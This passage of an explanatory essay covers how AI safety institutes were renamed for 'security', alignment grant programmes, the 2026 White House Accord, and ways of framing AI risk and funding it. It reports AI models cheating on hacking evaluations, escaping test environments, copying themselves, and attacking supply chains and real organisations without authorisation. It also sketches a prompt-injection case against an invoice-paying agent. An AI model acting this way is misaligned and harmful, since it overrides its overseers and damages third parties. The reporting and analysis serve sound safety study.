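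The consortium kept its old name for another 14 months. When NIST changed it in May 2026, the agency said the new name reflected expanded goals, including innovation and adoption, and would help carry out President Donald Trump's AI action plan. The National reported that six task groups would work on measuring and evaluating AI. It also reported that some of the earlier work would continue and that NIST was inviting new members.

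The international network's new name was the least political of the four. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it reflected a shared interest in testing methods that could keep pace with the technology. Britain became the network's coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed a test should have a clear purpose, be repeatable by others, and take account of different languages and cultures. They had not settled whether a test needs a "risk model" (a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm), which would have been an odd question for a network of safety institutes to leave open.

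Several of the network's members kept using the word "safety" in their own work. Canada and Australia each have an AI Safety Institute, and in June 2026 Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on "advanced AI safety and security".

### Whether the British institute's work changed

*Updates on AISI's work*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists 25 posts from before the renaming, the earliest from February 2024. Most are about tests of what models can do in hacking, chemistry and biology, about the strength of their safeguards, or about "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Judging by titles and summaries, none is mainly about bias, so the promise not to focus on bias removed little from the institute's published research.

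The change also narrowed the UK institute's remit. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had asked the institute to study societal questions, including the risk that AI in transport or emergency services would reinforce existing biases. The institute had invited grant applications on such topics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the government risked leaving a whole range of harms unaddressed.

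Meyer also concluded, wrongly, from the announcement that the institute was no longer watching societal risks and no longer seemed to be focusing on AI that runs amok. Within a month the institute had published its approach to misuse and loss of control, and that spring it released a test of whether models can copy themselves to other computers. It continued to study AI's influence on people, including whether chatbots misinform voters. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the director's account of the first year under the new name, reports more than 76,000 participants in a study of how AI persuades. The institute also began to publish on fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse and how criminals may use AI in future.

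The AI Security Institute's grants changed in a similar way. Its *Grants* describes a programme from before the renaming, Systemic AI Safety Grants, which supported 20 projects on how AI might disrupt hospitals, financial markets or power grids. A Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, less than three weeks after Kyle's speech, and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on "AI safety and security". The fund focused more on attackers who try to get around a model's safeguards, but it still covered unintended failures.

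In July 2025 the institute launched its biggest grant programme, the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million for research on AI alignment rather than crime or weapons. In the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that misaligned and highly capable systems could act in ways beyond human control. The first backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic.

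By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic funds had also joined the coalition. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which works out at about £450,000 per project.

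The winners had a wide range of approaches:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.
- Economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what a system should remember about its users and what it should deliberately forget.
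- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Current methods can produce strong models, but nobody can reliably predict which of many possible solutions the training will settle on.

At MIRI, a handful of mathematicians had studied the goals of future machines. By 2026 a government body, the AI Security Institute, was paying economists and physicists to work on a related problem. The commitment may not last. The institute had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now tells applicants that a similar programme is unlikely that year and that the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

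Misaligned behaviour became a larger part of the institute's own research in 2026. In April it described how it tests whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In September it found that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on.

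During one of the institute's own routine tests of hacking skills, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

This research can't be credited to the new name. Irving had joined by October 2024, and a post from that August had announced work on safety cases for loss of control. The institute had also grown, from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff recruited by 2026. Most importantly, models had become capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying. But the fear many people had in February 2025, that a security institute would study only human attackers, did not come true.

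### The election, the Paris speech and better models

The British announcement came three days after the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Meyer saw the renaming as part of a British strategy of aligning with Trump.

Vance's speech is unlikely to have caused the change by itself. Kyle's announcement included a new team, arrangements with two other ministries and an agreement with Anthropic, which officials could hardly have put together in the three days after the speech. They would have had much more time if they were responding to Trump's election the previous November. In his letter, Kyle gave other reasons, citing what the public expected of such an institute and a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter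 most to national security. He did not mention relations with Washington, but he would have had good reason to leave them out if they had influenced him. If the aim was to please the Trump administration, a new name was an easy way to do it, since most of the research could go on as before.

The order of events is clearer in the United States, where the new priorities came before the new names each time. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* begins its account with an executive order of 23 January 2025, in which Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models. NIST rewrote its partner agreement in March, Lutnick renamed the institute in June, and in July the White House published the action plan that NIST would cite when it renamed the consortium.

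Carvao (2025) argued that the American renaming marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) was more favourable, quoting Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name with support from both parties. Both accounts were partly right. Government testing of models for dangerous capabilities survived, but fairness disappeared from the partner agreement and competition with foreign AI became an official task. The reported draft is another reason not to give the name much weight, because officials were at one point ready to combine the word "safety" with much the same duties.

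American policy changed again while CAISI kept its name. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. The reason was a group of models that could find security flaws in software very quickly, and Anthropic's Mythos was the first to cause alarm. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" to 1 June. CAISI also continued its joint tests with its British counterpart. In late 2024 the two institutes had examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2026 they published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities and found that it trailed the leading American models, which fits the instruction to track foreign competitors.

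### Arguments over "security"

The word "security" makes it easier to involve defence ministries, police forces and intelligence agencies, which already have staff, money and legal powers for security and know how to act on a warning about weapons or hacking. It also suits conservative politicians who connect "AI safety" with censorship or opposition to business. Lutnick could attack the previous administration's standards and still order tests for biological weapons, because he could present those tests as protection against the country's enemies.

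The word "security" can also cover alignment research. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets the Alignment Project two tasks. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger "our collective security", even if the systems attempt them. The other is to design systems that do not attempt them. These tasks are close to Bostrom's capability control and motivation selection, described in terms a defence official could endorse. The hacking incidents of 2026 strengthened the connection between security and alignment, because a model that breaks into a company's computers without instructions is misaligned and has also caused a security breach.

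Still, there is little direct evidence that anyone took up the work because of the word "security". The British institute worked with national security agencies under both names, and the 800 applications were for a programme called "alignment".

One objection to the word "security" is that it leaves out people whom AI treats unfairly. A benefits system that wrongly rejects disabled applicants involves no attacker or threat to the state. Kyle answered that other programmes would deal with bias. That division is reasonable as long as those programmes have money and expert staff, but it also means that the government's best-equipped team for testing AI does not look for bias.

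Critics also expect security work to encourage secrecy and rivalry. Rivalry is clear in Lutnick's statement, which made American dominance of international AI standards a goal. Secrecy is harder to judge. The members of the international network acknowledged that being open about their methods could help others reproduce dangerous capabilities. The British institute gives away its main testing software and disclosed its own incident, so it has not become a closed organisation, but outsiders cannot know how much it withholds.

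Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a different concern on the day Britain renamed its institute. She welcomed the possibility that the British institute would examine the risks of using AI in defence, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to models being approved before they were ready. Such models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry.

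Two months later, Khlaaf and Myers West developed the argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They started from the ideas of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that engineers can estimate the size of a risk, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives have to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year, comparable to the routine risks of life.

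Starr also distinguished two ways to count harm. The first treats harm to each person as more serious the longer it lasts, so a year of disability for one person is worse than a day of disability for each of 365 people. The second counts only the total, so the two cases are equal. Starr thought that military organisations and autocracies rely too much on totals, while democracies use a mixture of the two methods.

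Khlaaf and Myers West argued that no public body had set such a limit for AI, and that companies and AI safety organisations had filled the gap. These groups cite an arms race with China, or speculative threats to human existence, to argue that the United States must adopt AI quickly. Compared with those dangers, the ordinary failures of a military system look acceptable. According to the paper, the same groups have also borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) and loosened their meaning, so a model can appear to have passed the kind of test required of a reactor. Khlaaf and Myers West called this "safety revisionism" and expected it to leave armed forces with unreliable systems that an enemy could exploit.

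They objected to the AI industry's use of "safety" as much as to "security", so restoring the old names would not satisfy them. They wanted governments to judge military AI by the limits that already apply to other systems that lives depend on.

The British institute's record answers part of the criticism, because the institute has found many vulnerabilities in AI systems rather than simply declaring them safe. According to Beaumont, its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, and a larger exercise on AI agents found 62,000. Also, not everyone who fears extinction wants faster adoption. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported the launch of a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

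The point about independence is harder to answer, because the institute depends on companies for early access to their models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all support the Alignment Project. This doesn't prove that the institute has softened a finding, but Khlaaf had asked for evaluators without such ties.

### Safety practices return: the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that he ordered federal agencies the same day to use for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

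1. Internal controls monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, and keep models from entering other computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
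4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The list combines the national security risks that Lutnick had told CAISI to focus on with the older concern about what models do of their own accord. The administration also returned to the word "safety". The companies agreed to develop best practices for "AI safety", and in December the White House said they would form teams to monitor "model safety". Hiscott and Hendrycks also described the commitments as AI safety practices.

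Incidents explain the return better than any change of name. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called these the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet and saw the accord as Washington's response. By then the administration had removed "safety" from the names of the institute and the consortium, but it still used the word for models that behaved in unwanted ways.

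The accord is voluntary, though its text allows for laws or regulations later. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

The September document had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December after meeting with a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

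| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

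At Bletchley, governments claimed a role in testing the most advanced models. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor has no deadline. The minimum standards due in January are also internal. Unless Congress or an agency steps in, the developers will decide how much risk is acceptable, the arrangement Khlaaf and Myers West objected to.

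## Accident, misuse or structure: which disciplines each cause brought in

Calling AI a security problem suggests that an attacker is the likely cause of harm. By 2019, writers on AI policy commonly recognized two causes: accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that both categories draw attention to the last link in a causal chain, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. People then propose remedies such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, which don't change the conditions that made the harm likely.

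"Thinking About Risks From AI" uses the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the avalanche off. Its historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies mobilised by rail on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and commit everything at once. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this pressure contributed to a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions, even though the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them.

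Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this third way of looking at risk "structural." An analyst using it asks whether the danger would have been about the same if one person or one system had behaved differently. If so, the analyst should look at the incentives and surroundings that everyone faced.

AI can change the environment in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the other might escalate first in a crisis for fear of losing them, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The environment can also change how people build AI. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system.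 Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people worried about misuse looked to experts in fields such as biotechnology, while people worried about accidents looked to machine learning scientists and engineers. They wanted their article to draw in social scientists and historians as well, because these scholars study how segregation or war can come about without anyone intending it. The three-part division soon reached legal scholarship. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for accidents, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and others for misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe for structure.

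### Accidents: safety engineering

Engineers had studied accidents in aircraft and power stations for decades before anyone applied their methods to AI. In a hazard analysis, they list the losses they want to prevent, work out how the system could cause each one, and add safeguards. Older methods mostly looked for a part that might break. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that looking for such parts was not enough, because small faults can combine into a disaster nobody foresaw in a complex plant where one failure quickly triggers the next.

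In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a model of accidents that covers the interactions between software, equipment and people. She and a colleague used it to build a method called System Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts look for instructions that would be unsafe in some circumstances even if every part works. In a hospital, for example, a program's accurate warning about a patient might arrive too late, or reach a nurse who has learned to ignore its warnings after many false alarms. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that the method needs adapting for AI. Engineers agree that an aircraft that could crash is unsafe, but there is often no such agreement about what makes an AI product unsafe.

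The usual remedies for accidents are testing, gradual release and several layers of safeguards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recommends all three and criticises AI developers for often following the habits of consumer software, where a failure is merely inconvenient. The best evidence that safety engineering attracted funding is the US National Science Foundation's 2023 programme on safe learning systems, whose grant winners were mostly engineers.

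Accident research has also led some writers back to structural causes. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. They conclude that an organisation can follow all its safety procedures and still produce a catastrophe. But all three cases ended in disaster, so the comparison cannot show how often the same pressures do no harm.

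### Misuse: biosecurity, cybersecurity and criminology

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes harm caused by incompetence. It divides misuse into steps: someone acquires the capabilities needed, the misuse reaches its victims, and the authorities respond. Different specialists know how to intervene at each step.

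Biosecurity and chemical weapons control offer ways to stop misuse. A model that can design a new poison is dangerous only if someone can also make the poison, so controls on chemical ingredients help whether or not the AI is restricted. Researchers have also discussed reviewing AI papers for danger before publication, partly because of lessons from biotechnology.

Cybersecurity specialists contribute threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) separates attacks from unintentional failures because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines". People in the two disciplines can judge the same product differently. A filter that stops 99.9% of harmful requests may satisfy someone checking its average performance. But if each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries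 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Criminologists and police deal with the later steps. Anderljung and Hazell suggest letting police with a warrant trace AI-written text to a user, and punishing offenders to deter others. Victims are often too embarrassed to report the crime, which makes it hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues therefore cite a survey, a standard tool of criminology, in which 2.2% of more than 16,000 people in ten countries said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Britain's AI Security Institute made crime a speciality in 2025 with its criminal misuse team.

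These remedies can also do harm, because restricting a model may stop more legitimate users than criminals. Anderljung and Hazell support such restrictions only when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the restriction can be narrow.

### Structure: international relations, economics and political science

The structural view came from political scientists. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale. Allan Dafoe had studied reputation and honour as motives for war, and he directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. OpenAI and the institute supported their work. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, later hired Dafoe.

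International relations supplied the idea that a state's efforts to protect itself can look like preparations for attack. Economists study why AI might favour large companies or replace workers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the social sciences had been slow to take up AI, with economics a partial exception. Political scientists study the institutions that could change everyone's incentives at once. The typical remedy is regulation or legal liability within a country, and an agreement between countries, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Such an agreement requires a shared definition of the problem and a way to punish violations.

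*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) proposes mapping the causal chains, simulating them and running exercises to prepare policymakers and national security officials. The British institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants have put some public money into structural questions.

### One rushed release, three diagnoses

An invented case shows how the three views differ. A company is developing an AI agent that pays invoices for small businesses. It learns that a rival will soon launch a similar agent, so it cuts testing from eight weeks to two and launches first. The company's agent has a flaw that makes it follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads. Criminals send invoices containing hidden instructions, and the agent pays the invoices.

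| View | What went wrong | Who can help | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Tests missed a flaw | Safety engineers | Hazard analysis, a gradual launch and human approval of large payments |
| Misuse | Criminals exploited the agent | Security specialists and police | Simulated attacks, monitoring of payments and prosecution |
| Structure | Launching first paid better than testing | Economists, lawyers and political scientists | Liability for customers' losses and minimum tests for every company |

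Simple arithmetic supports the structural diagnosis. Suppose five companies are racing and each has an independent 30% chance of launching an agent with such a flaw. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If one company tests carefully enough to bring its own chance to zero, the overall chance falls only to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A rule that brought all five companies down to 5% would reduce the overall chance to about 23%. But engineers and security specialists would still have to decide what the tests should contain, and the careful company's own customers would be safer even without a rule.

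### Does "accident" excuse negligence?

Krueger argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He objected that "accident" absolves developers who should have known better, and that "misuse" misleadingly suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. He thought most people are only somewhat selfish, and so are willing to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large personal benefit.

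Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that when people discuss a product, the word "accident" seems to imply blame. He gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while also blaming Boeing. He thought "structural" was instead the word that suggested no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there was a rhetorical case against "structural". But he worried that without the term, people would think developers only had to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives pushing them to be less careful.

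Steven Byrnes also defended the word "accident", noting that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. Many newcomers assume that the danger must come from a villain, and he wanted a way to tell them that an AI system might kill everyone even though nobody who switched it on wanted that. Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would work better, since researchers who did not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was not about them. Krueger said he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed, since neither word would fit if two armies' AI systems fought as their generals wished and humanity died in the crossfire.

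Later writers have used "accident" both with and without the implication Krueger disliked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes it by defining accidents as failures that occur even though developers mean well and follow reasonable safety practices. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead lists better accountability among the remedies for unintentional harm.

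The term "structural" is weak in a different way, because it has no clear boundary. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone and recommended by Krueger, explains that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk. The Uber crash involved both incompetence and bad incentives, so it belongs under two headings. If so, Krueger's claim that most of the risk is structural has no definite meaning until someone says how strong the incentives must be for a risk to count as structural.

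In a later comment, the post's main author preferred to ask how much malice, incompetence and incentives each contributed. Another comment recommended a scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have expected. On that scale, the company that knowingly cut its testing was at least negligent, and probably reckless, whatever its competitors were doing.

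### What newer work keeps and changes

Two people from this debate later helped revise the classification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans and has Dafoe as a co-author, kept misuse and structural risks but split accidents into mistakes and misalignment. In a mistake, the system does not know that it will cause harm, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

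The split changes which discipline leads. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes largely to standard safety engineering. They treat a misaligned system as an adversary and borrow controls from computer security, like those a company uses against an untrustworthy employee. They put structural risks outside the paper's scope, because these often require new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily create. That is a reasonable limit for a company's technical plan, but if every developer sets the same limit, work on structural risks falls to governments and universities.

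The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) also keeps three categories, which it describes as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Its systemic risks cover only one of the two directions from 2019, the effects of AI on society. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database that combines 65 earlier classifications and 1,612 risks, according to *Astra* (2026). It sorts causes by who or what acted, whether the harm was intended and when it occurred, which leaves no obvious place for incentives. Structural concerns have also entered research plans as "societal resilience". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for work on it because disruption may arrive as a cascade of harms across society.

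The most developed structural account of an existential catastrophe is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, 2025). It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden takeover or any plot by AI systems. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people's work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.

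If AI replaced most workers, wages would shrink and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. A state that taxed AI profits rather than its citizens' earnings would have less reason to represent those citizens. Companies and states that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that did not. All of this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked. The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supported everyone who had lost a job, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

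Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing its revenues and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. They call for help from economics, political science, sociology and anthropology, among other fields. None of the six authors lists an affiliation with an economics or political science department, so their paper is better evidence that those disciplines were wanted than that they had joined the work. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such accounts and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled before AI could do most jobs, institutions would still need people.

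In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan uses social science research on how innovations spread to argue that AI's effects depend on the slow work of turning inventions into products and getting organisations to adopt them. He worries more about unchecked capitalism than about superintelligence, and considers strong democratic institutions the best defence against catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such institutions would keep serving people they no longer needed.

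### Does an enemy attract government money?

Framing AI risk as misuse has a political advantage, because governments already have police forces and armies to deal with enemies. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that security hawks find the unrestricted spread of AI untenable because it will empower the enemies of the state. It would be natural for public money to favour work on misuse.

The known grants do not show that misuse gets the most money. The National Science Foundation's programme excluded research on attackers, and the British institute's largest programme is for alignment. But published grants leave out what armies, police and intelligence agencies spend on the malicious use of AI, which could be far more than the grants total. Without those figures, nobody can say which cause gets the most.

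The case that an identifiable target attracts government action is stronger. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan compare two defences against misuse, nonproliferation (keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands) and resilience (for example, screening orders for synthetic biology and helping hospitals and schools secure their computers). They favour resilience because competitors can match the most advanced models within months, and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

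Yet Kapoor and Narayanan find that the US government has done little about resilience, although the attackers are the same in both cases. They suspect the reason is that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. A president acting alone can restrict AI companies, and doing so is "morally satisfying" because the burden falls on those who created the risk. On this account, companies are also the convenient target because officials can locate them. Kapoor and Narayanan nonetheless expect that enforcing strict nonproliferation would be far more burdensome than investing in resilience.

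## Justifying the work by the far future or by people alive today

People who ask for money to reduce AI risk have to say whom the money would protect. They can point to people alive today, who might die in a catastrophe, or to the far larger number who could live in later centuries if humanity survives. The second argument draws on longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill made the case for longtermism in a popular 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*. That same year, some people who shared his worries about AI argued that newcomers did not need to hear about longtermism.

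### Counting future people

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the stars. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, at about 10¹³ and assumed that each could support 10¹⁰ people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put reducing existential risk before everything else, including faster technological development. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

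Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defended the stronger view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. They compared AI safety with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and guessed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Each $100 would then lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. They thought any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives was at least 10²⁴, but even with a much more cautious 10¹⁴, $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives.

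The result depends heavily on counting future people. If only the 8 billion or so people alive today count, the same assumptions give 0.008 lives saved per $100, about a third of what the nets achieve. But if the chance of catastrophe is 1% rather than 0.1%, the figure rises to 0.08, and AI safety saves more lives per dollar than the nets even when only people alive today count. Whether a donor needs longtermism to justify the work can therefore depend on how large they think the risk is.

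Many people reject the premise that it would be a great loss if future people never existed. Thornley's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism* notes that shaping superintelligence could still matter to those who reject it, because it may affect whether the people who do exist later have good or bad lives. Another objection is that it seems fanatical to spend $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the money could certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill took this objection seriously, but replied that never acting on small probabilities also has implausible consequences, and that these probabilities may not be small enough for the problem to arise.

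### The case without longtermism

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that longtermism was a poor way to introduce AI risk. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. On that forecast, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and people can care about that without holding any view about the far future. He also thought this argument would lead critics to focus on whether the risk is really high, which was the question that most needed an answer.

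Neel Nanda made a similar case in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022). He worked full-time on AI safety and had recently joined Anthropic, but he was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and did not really consider himself a longtermist. He said these views made almost no difference to what he did. He argued that a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction within his lifetime was enough to justify the work, and that each extra premise in an introduction was another point at which a newcomer might stop listening. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* made the same argument to a general political audience.

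Bostrom had already considered this argument in 2003, in a section on people who count only the welfare of those who exist. He calculated that extinction would cut six billion lives short by an average of about 40 years, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. He wrote that for someone with this view, reducing existential risk would be very important but not automatically the top priority.

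### What a government should pay

American agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies call this the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is close to the figures they use.

A programme that cuts the risk of death for all 330 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 lives in expectation, worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each. But the 0.1 is an assumption. The table below assumes that the programme removes a tenth of the risk, and varies the initial risk.

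| Initial risk that everyone dies | Reduction in percentage points | Expected American lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3,300,000 | $33 trillion |
| 1% | 0.1 | 330,000 | $3.3 trillion |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 33,000 | $330 billion |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 3,300 | $33 billion |

A programme that cost $400 billion would be worth the money at a risk of 1% but not at 0.1%.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, used that cost for a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They assumed that the package would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and they made the rest of the calculation deliberately cautious. They defined a catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives, rather than the 330,000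 it would save if the catastrophe killed everyone. They valued each life at $7 million and discounted the total by 7% a year for ten years, which gave a benefit of $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit would exceed the cost even without counting future generations.

Shulman and Thornley had no data from which to derive the 0.1-point figure. They asked readers to imagine many worlds consistent with present evidence and claimed that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. By their own figures, it would stop being worthwhile at about one in 1,600. That is a small margin for a guess, though they thought the true effect was probably five times larger. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so that part alone would need to prevent a catastrophe in only about one world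 in 65,000 to be worthwhile.

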